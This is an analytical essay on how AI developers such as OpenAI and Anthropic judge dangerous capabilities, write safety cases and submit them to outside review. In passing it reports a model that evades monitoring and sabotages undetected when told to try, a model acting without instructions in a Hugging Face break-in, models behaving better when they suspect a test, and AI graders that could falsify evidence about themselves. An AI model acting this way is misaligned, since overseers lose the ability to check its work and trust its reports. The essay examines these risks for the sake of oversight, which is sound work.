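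Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company added safeguards such as a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower model to check whether the answers were dangerous.

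OpenAI had no written rule like Anthropic's that required it to assume the worst, but its framework commits it to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, before any formal finding. OpenAI recalled a year later that it had outlined its preparations for models that might reach High in biology in June 2025. Early preparation matters because money already spent no longer counts toward c. If a developer has spent $80 million of the $100 million before it has to decide, the remaining cost is $20 million, and the threshold drops from 1% to 0.2%. OpenAI also expected to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so a High rating would cost less each time.

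Conversely, a developer that puts off preparing will face a high c on the day of the decision, and can then argue that caution is too expensive. The rule can't show whether the developer is to blame for the high c.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was a harder case because the precaution was much more expensive. At Critical, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that even a model forecast to reach Critical would need extra safeguards during development, and that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

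On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The word in the framework is "halt", but OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. Work that met the controls continued under monitoring.

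On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold and that it was moving safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. On 28 August, it restarted its paused large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

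Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on when the duty to halt began. On a lenient reading, it began only when OpenAI found that Astra was Critical, and the company had its safeguards ready by then, so it never had to halt. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have treated Astra as Critical as soon as it couldn't rule that out, and stopped all development until it had specified the standard. Anthropic had similarly treated Opus 4 as above its threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The framework's text better supports the lenient reading, since it requires a halt for a model that meets the threshold.

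The partial pause was also a reasonable response to the evidence. In early August OpenAI faced a substantial chance of serious danger and had an obvious way to learn more within weeks. Tighter controls were far less disruptive than a complete halt, and they reduced the harm Astra could do in the meantime. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, argued that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delaying for a fixed period.

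It's much harder for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI met the standard. The halt was supposed to last until OpenAI had specified a standard, and only OpenAI knows exactly what it specified. The company described Astra's safeguards at length, but it doesn't seem to have published a general Critical standard to compare them with. It had expected to update the framework first and did not. The system card includes a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI withheld some details that might help attackers.

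Classifying Astra as Critical also took judgment. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one that it recalled from memory.

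OpenAI's experts then gave Astra two real targets, a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public one. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account and gaining full control.

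Two targets are not "many", and the results from Irregular, an outside security company, were mixed. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are weak evidence that Astra lacks the ability, but a different group of experts could still have reviewed the same evidence and kept Astra at High.

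OpenAI chose to risk the safer of the two possible mistakes, as Rudner would have recommended for a danger this serious. But by September this required little sacrifice, because the safeguards existed and calling the model Critical no longer prevented its release. If the label had meant another six months without a product, people at the company would have had a strong incentive to find the evidence less convincing.

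The safeguards also left some risk. Without the additional production filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyberattack requests written to trick it, while its predecessor refused 59%. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own searches had found some, which it then worked to block. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when researchers told it to try. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable without giving a probability or an expected loss.

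### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 partly because the old policy gave it an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold. Such a declaration would have committed the company to very costly protections or even a pause.

Anthropic hoped that tying safeguards to capability thresholds would make its staff treat safeguards as launch requirements, and that other companies would copy the policy. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In Anthropic's view, the first two hopes largely came true. The third did not, mainly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

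Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those results aren't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high, and the wet-lab trial was inconclusive. Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation could not yet give decisive answers.

Anthropic applied its own safeguards despite the uncertainty, but found that the same uncertainty gave it a weak case for action by others. The c/L rule shows why both can be true. A company that can add filters at a modest cost needs only a small probability of danger to justify them. A government considering expensive protections for a whole industry, or a rival considering a delay to its main product, has a much larger c and will want much better evidence. How much evidence governments should demand before they make laws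 is a separate dispute, but an inconclusive capability test was unlikely to settle it in Anthropic's favor.

Anthropic's two further reasons for the rewrite were that politicians had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that some of the protections for more capable models looked impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

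Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Security strong enough to stop most government hackers from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

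### Candor or retreat

The best argument for the change is that one company's pause may do little good. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and a pause would cost each of them $3 billion. If only one pauses, attackers use the other's model, and the pause averts just $2 billion of expected harm. If both pause, they avert $10 billion at a total cost of $6 billion. On these figures, a pause is worth its cost only if both developers pause. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer falls behind, it can no longer do safety research on the most capable models, and less careful developers take the lead.

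Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed version 3 for GovAI, think this problem is real. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could have honored its commitment to pause and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the commitment but used an escape clause to avoid pausing, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why. Anthropic chose the third option, which Williams and Freund prefer.

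The escape clause makes the old policy look less strict than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, version 3 mostly removed a promise the company was unlikely to keep.

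But they also list losses. Breaking a public promise to pause would have been embarrassing and might have brought in regulators. Publicly reporting that the risk is too high, and then releasing the model anyway, would probably cause less trouble. Anthropic also used to promise that, before using a model able to do the work of its entry-level researchers, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In version 3, a similar argument is only a recommendation to the industry, and it applies at a higher threshold.

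The change of default may matter more than any single item. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would lead to the same protections if everyone knew what rivals were doing, but when nobody is sure, the old policy kept the stronger protections in place and the new one does not. Anthropic has therefore moved away from the "cannot rule out" standard for its most demanding precautions, though it keeps the less demanding ones that the standard led to.

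SaferAI had objected to an earlier loosening in the second version, issued in October 2024. It complained that Anthropic was replacing precise thresholds and safeguards with more qualitative descriptions, which are harder for outsiders to hold the company to. Anthropic could now fairly reply that precise capability thresholds are of little use if tests can't show whether a model has crossed them. But that reply doesn't apply to safeguards, because a company can specify exactly what protection it will provide even when it can't measure the danger precisely.

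The argument about rivals doesn't excuse every omission either. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Both measures would burden the company little and would be worth taking whatever other companies did. They also argue that if regulation is the only solution to the problem Anthropic describes, the company should push harder for it.

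Anthropic was right to stop implying that it would pause alone if it didn't intend to, but it could have replaced that promise with a more honest one. It could publish the probability of catastrophe at which it would delay a release by three months even if no rival did the same, along with its estimates of what the delay would cost and how much harm it would avert. These numbers would be rough, and Anthropic might need to change them later. But its staff would know before the next ambiguous test result what level of risk calls for a delay, and outsiders could object to that threshold before a product release depended on it.

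## Safety cases, risk reports and independent review

When tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, a developer can still argue from everything it knows that the model is safe enough to use. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that it should be structured, able to withstand criticism, and specific to the setting where people will use the system. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that AI companies do the same.

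A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this chatbot is safe enough to release." The author divides it into sub-claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. A careful author also lists defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a step of the argument. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when a beginner uses the chatbot to grow a dangerous virus. Others only remove the reason for believing the claim. If the developer discovers that its grading software marked correct answers as wrong, the chatbot may still be harmless, but its low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is no longer evidence of that.

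### A short safety case for a chatbot

Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot through its own app for six months. The developer's top claim is that the chatbot won't give people with little biology training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The percentages below are invented. Each is the developer's confidence in a sub-claim, assuming the sub-claims above it are true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Confidence |
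|---|---|---|---|
| People can use the chatbot only through the app | A security audit | Someone steals the model | 98% |
| The tests cover the steps where beginners usually fail | Interviews with virologists | Beginners mostly fail at a step that has no test | 80% |
| The chatbot scores low even when skilled testers try to raise its score | Results with refusals switched off and ten attempts per question | A new scaffold doubles the score | 95% |
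| The chatbot is not hiding its ability | Extra training on the tasks barely raises the score | The model's written reasoning mentions failing on purpose | 97% |
| The chatbot won't gain relevant abilities during the six months | A rule that staff retest it after every change | A team adds a new tool without retesting | 95% |

Multiplying the five figures gives about 69%. The remaining 31% is the chance that the argument fails at some point. The chance that the chatbot is dangerous is lower, because the chatbot could be harmless for reasons the argument leaves out. But 69% is still poor support for a claim about biological weapons.

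The second sub-claim is the least certain. If the developer became certain of the other four, the total would rise only to 80%. Raising the second alone from 80% to 90% would bring the total to 77%. The developer should therefore stop refining its tests and observe beginners at work. In the wet-lab trial of 2025, many volunteers chose the wrong materials at a step that the original analysis had counted as a success, and a virologist asked where beginners fail might not have predicted this mistake either.

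Weak tests make it harder for a developer to make a safety case, because it has to argue that its model is safe. Under a threshold test, the developer may release the model unless a test shows danger, so a weak test works in its favor. Anthropic's former rule of assuming that a model had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out had some of the same effect as requiring a safety case. A safety case can also cover safeguards as well as the model's abilities. A developer whose chatbot could help a beginner do something dangerous can still argue that its filters and identity checks will stop the beginner from getting that help.

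The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge whether the argument is convincing, whereas anyone can see whether a score is above a line.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic began to write such arguments because its test results were no longer clear. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automating entry-level research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but also published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by the model was low.

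Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic promises to explain how each model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behavior, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

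The section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against people's intentions, in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a safety case, though it isn't called one. The third of its eight claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's behavioral tests each make such misalignment unlikely, and experiments with deliberately bad training and the training these models actually went through each make it somewhat unlikely. The sixth claim is that even if the third is wrong, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

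How much assurance this gives depends on whether the four lines of evidence could fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and a reader starts from even odds of hidden misalignment. If the four lines are independent, the chance of hidden misalignment falls to about 0.6%. If they all depend on one assumption, such as that the models don't behave better when they suspect a test, the chance could be as high as 15%. Suppose also that "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work. The same ratings could then mean about a 0.2% chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain, if the lines are independent, or about 6% if they share an assumption.

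Anthropic lists the assumption about testing among the section's limitations, along with the possibilities that models are better at acting covertly than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale. These are defeaters, and Anthropic deserves credit for writing them down. It would help readers more if Anthropic also said how far each one would raise its estimate.

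In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" at each capability threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument should be that using a developer's products or stealing its models won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not say how probable the conclusion must be for an argument to count as strong. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. It expects to meet the standard for known chemical and biological weapons itself but does not guarantee that it will. It promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument.

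The August report also contained a real defeater. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted 11 months, so roughly 400,000 exchanges a day went unfiltered. Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The gap does not show that any contractor asked for help with a weapon, but a reader who relied on the filters in February had less reason for confidence than it seemed.

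Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, so the policy worked in this respect. The February report should still make readers wary of any safety case that describes a safeguard without evidence that it is switched on everywhere. A simple automated check could provide good evidence by sending a harmless test phrase through every route to the model each day and confirming that the filter reacts.

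### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In guidelines published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This early timing makes sense because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so a safety case that OpenAI wrote only for the release would have come too late.

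*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The safety case covers how training could produce bad behavior, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors the model in real time. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. After the team responsible for the run writes the case, another staff member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The team has to answer the dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a new problem, such as a security hole, that could invalidate the case.

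Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than to continue it. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw and each of three leaders has a 50% chance of noticing it. If they work independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 50% of the time. In practice, the three read the same documents and work for the same company, so the benefit is probably smaller. Individual vetoes are still a considerable change from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, under which the safety group only advises.

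OpenAI published these as guidelines and said that it was still putting them into practice and expected them to change. It plans to make safety cases available to internal oversight bodies and to give auditors enough access to verify them. Its promise to publish covers the results of investigations into serious incidents but not the safety cases themselves, so outsiders may read about why a safety case failed without having seen it.

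### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

Older industries have learned that a safety case can be worse than useless. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance plane of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached an air pipe that was very hot. The plane's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

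The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss of the plane. The people who worked on the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, an independent adviser that was supposed to check the work, approved it.

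In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She wanted safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, since its designers already believe it is safe.

AI developers could easily make the Nimrod mistake of assuming that a system is safe because of its record. Anthropic's argument from experience with earlier models resembles "it has flown for thirty years". It is weaker in one way, because a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, while the Nimrod remained the same type of aircraft. Anthropic does not rely on this argument alone, and nobody should ignore a good record. But a safety team that is reassured because its last five models were fine should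 ask what would have looked different if the sixth were unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter and clearer, and to rename them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for risk. In *Assurance 2.0*, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to search actively for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and record how they dealt with each one. Confirmation bias also affects threshold tests, as when a team explains away an inconvenient score. With a written argument, critics can at least see which step to attack.

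OpenAI's dissent is a sensible answer to Leveson because it organizes skepticism by assigning one person to argue that the run is unsafe. It will work only if the dissenter has enough time, can see the raw data and doesn't depend on the training team for promotion. OpenAI could check this by publishing how often a dissent has delayed or changed a run. Fifty dissents in a row with no effect would mean either that the safety cases were extremely good or that the dissents were a formality.

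AI also raises difficulties that aircraft engineers mostly avoid. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers first draw a boundary around the system and specify its operating conditions. They then usually consider harm from intended use, not from attackers. A general-purpose chatbot has no such well-defined operating conditions, since people use it for everything from homework to hacking, and attackers are one of the main worries. A developer that draws the boundary too narrowly will leave some risks unaddressed. For example, a safety case that covered only Anthropic's public products would have left out the contractors.

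Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects more broadly to a proposal under which a company could deploy a model only after making a convincing argument for its safety, and would have to halt development if outside auditors were not convinced. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under great pressure to approve, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The safety argument would also miss dangers that exist before deployment, such as theft of the methods for building the model. Westover also worries, though less, that auditors might halt work for too long.

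The point about approval is the strongest, and the Nimrod's safety case supports it, because it reassured people who might otherwise have looked harder at the plane. But Westover objects to safety cases as the main restraint on AI development, and still wants developers to assess risk. A company that has to write down its argument and open it to criticism will probably notice more problems than one that doesn't. Letting the company develop AI faster in exchange would be a mistake.

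### Evidence that AI systems helped to produce

Developers increasingly use AI to write tests, grade answers, search logs and draft analysis. If the model being evaluated, or a closely related one, does this work, a flaw in the model could also distort the evidence about that flaw.

In its industry-wide recommendations for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic writes that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be good at deceiving people. It therefore recommends that developers follow "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. It doesn't say what would meet such standards. The recommendation also applies only once models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. AI can corrupt evidence well before that, for example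 by giving a related model's answers higher grades than they deserve.

Spot checks by people can show that an AI system's grades are mostly right, but they can easily miss a single important error. Suppose the system grades 10,000 transcripts, and people recheck 300 at random and find no mistakes. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of the grades, or 100 transcripts, are likely to be wrong. This holds even if the system is trying to deceive the checkers, as long as its grades are final before anyone picks the sample and the checkers can recognize a wrong grade. But if the system has falsified only the grade of the most important transcript, the sample has just a 3% chance of including it.

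The developer can reduce this danger by having a person read every transcript that would change its decision. It can also plant transcripts with known misbehavior and count how many the AI system flags, although a system that recognizes the planted ones could flag only those. A grader from another company is less likely to share the model's flaws or to favor it. The developer also needs original records that no model can alter. OpenAI's guidelines require such records for training, testing and internal use.

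Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. This may well be useful, because a model can find arithmetic errors or a missing step, and people can check its objections themselves. But if Claude had found no problems, that should not have reassured anyone worried about Claude.

### Who checks the argument inside the company

Colleagues who did not write a safety case are best placed to check it quickly, so it matters whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that it did, which OpenAI denies. Nobody appears to have lost a job. According to Constantin, both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular subjects, with separate people for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says its research leaders for those two areas and for self-improvement all report to Saachi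 Jain, its head of safety.

Constantin worries that no single team now has the whole picture. That is a real risk for a safety case, which can fail because of how its parts fit together. The break-in at Hugging Face involved both hacking skill and a tendency to act without instructions, and a cybersecurity specialist might reasonably have considered only the first. A head of safety with enough staff could put the parts together. Whether OpenAI has a team called Preparedness matters much less than whether someone other than the people training the model is responsible for the complete argument.

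OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee provides another check, and there is some evidence that it is more than a formality. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Outsiders can't judge these requests without learning what the committee was worried about and what changed.

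### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic has the more detailed public rules for external reviewers. Reviewers need experience with how evaluations can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic shouldn't choose a team whose income and success depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. These rules don't cover ordinary friendships or hopes of a future job, which are probably common in such a small field. The Trust's power to approve reviewers is therefore important, as long as the Trust asks about both.

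Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or keep dangerous information from spreading. It has to disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. Reviewers get a version with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. They say publicly whether the other redactions were reasonable and whether any of the missing material affects their disagreements with Anthropic. This is a good arrangement because readers who can't see a redacted paragraph can at least learn from someone who has read it whether it matters.

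Anthropic has to commission a full review only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions must prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully judging the conclusions. For a model below that threshold, a review is optional unless the Trust asks for one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report and thought it should at least ask for one next time. Anthropic does show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides too much.

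### What the published reviews found

Anthropic has nevertheless let METR review its arguments several times. The first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic revised its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR reviewed both the 11 February 2026 version and the 3 March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but thought some parts of the report would benefit from more analysis.

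METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this largely on its own evidence and did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion. This is a serious criticism because a safety case is supposed to give readers enough evidence to reach its conclusion themselves.

Two more reviews followed the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the eight-claim argument about misalignment. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future. Even an unused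 veto makes published reviews less informative, because readers can't tell how many critical reviews were never published.

The terms were already better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had extensive internal data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR was free to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic should already have been preparing for the next threshold, whatever the current risk.

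These reviews came out 97 and 113 days after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, which would be much more useful, because a review that arrives after a bad decision can only improve the next safety case. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

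### What outsiders cannot repeat

An outsider with an ordinary account can test the finished product, including its filters. This gives some idea of how the filters perform, but it can't show what the model would do without them, how it behaved in training or what the developer's employees use it for. Someone who reads an unredacted report can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate. To check that, reviewers need the original records and a version of the model without safeguards.

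Companies decide who gets this access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment, depended on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreeing to take part. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A company may have good reasons to refuse a particular evaluator, but if it can refuse them all, outsiders can't treat the absence of bad findings as reassuring.

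Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra says evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and readers can tell a good evaluator from one that is friendly to the company. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods for that investigation but withheld its prompts and code, so readers can't repeat the work exactly.

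Publishing everything would be reckless where the evidence concerns weapons, but a developer could still give two independent reviewers the same records and have each write down an estimate of the risk before seeing the other's. Anthropic's policy guarantees only that at least one reviewer sees each section, and lets the company divide the sections among reviewers by expertise. A second reviewer would cost more, but if one put the risk at 0.1% and the other at 5%, everyone would learn how much the conclusion depended on who reviewed the evidence.

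## Whether governments should wait for evidence

Developers can refuse all outside review unless a law requires it. Lawmakers know less about the models than developers do, and they work more slowly. Some experts advise them to delay strict rules until the evidence of danger is stronger. Others reply that the evidence will stay weak until the law requires companies to produce it.

### The fight over SB 1047

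The phrase "evidence-based AI policy" spread in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote objections to the bill in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

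Newsom also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. The AI policy publication Transformer granted that no AI system had yet helped an amateur make a biological weapon, but pointed out that ideally there will never be evidence of one doing so. Newsom's two statements conflict if evidence means only a record of past catastrophes, but they are compatible if it also includes capability tests, laboratory trials and near misses.

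Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, and uplift trials try to do so. But the wet-lab trial of 2025 produced ambiguous results about models that companies had already replaced. A government that waits for clear results could wait through many generations of models.

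### The case for evidence-based policy

The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made a more careful case in 2024, asking that risks "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complained that the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them. Bommasani and 19 others gave a fuller version of the argument in July 2025.

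Bommasani and colleagues note that what counts as evidence differs between fields. Health officials mostly want trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. For AI, the researchers ask for evidence that is credible and helps a government decide what to do, rather than adopting one field's standard. They think marginal risk is often the most useful thing to know. They accept that AI already causes harm through scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias and privacy violations, but consider the evidence partial for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

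They think governments can still act on the second group, because policy can produce the missing evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release and ask testers to disclose who paid them, how long they had and whether they were free to publish bad results. Companies would have to tell the public about their safety practices, since journalists and academics are often the first to find a harm. Researchers would get legal protection for probing models in good faith. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards by getting it to answer a dangerous request now usually breaks the company's terms of service and risks a ban or a lawsuit.

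Bommasani and colleagues also recommend defenses that would be useful even without AI, such as more secure software and measures aimed at companies that sell biological materials. A government can justify these without knowing the marginal risk, because criminals attack poorly protected hospitals whether or not they have AI. The proposal is weakest on restrictions, because it doesn't specify how much evidence would justify blocking a model and mostly leaves it to future work to plan which evidence should lead to which response.

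### The argument against waiting

Casper and colleagues start from the premise that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers and developers both prefer what is easy to measure. Researchers also have little data on disasters that have never happened, and a good record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth. Much of the research also depends on the industry. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

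Casper and colleagues infer that a government that demands strong evidence will neglect some risks because nobody has studied them properly. This follows if the biases in the evidence mostly hide danger, but some may exaggerate it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. Hiscott mentions a cynical theory that executives overstate the risks so that regulators will depend on them for advice. Governments therefore need evidence from people who have no stake in the answer, because they can't correct for bias just by assuming that the risks are worse than they look.

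Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what a company may do. Process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts, govern how it goes about its work. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the understanding.

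They list 15 such goals, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had one, a national AI institute.

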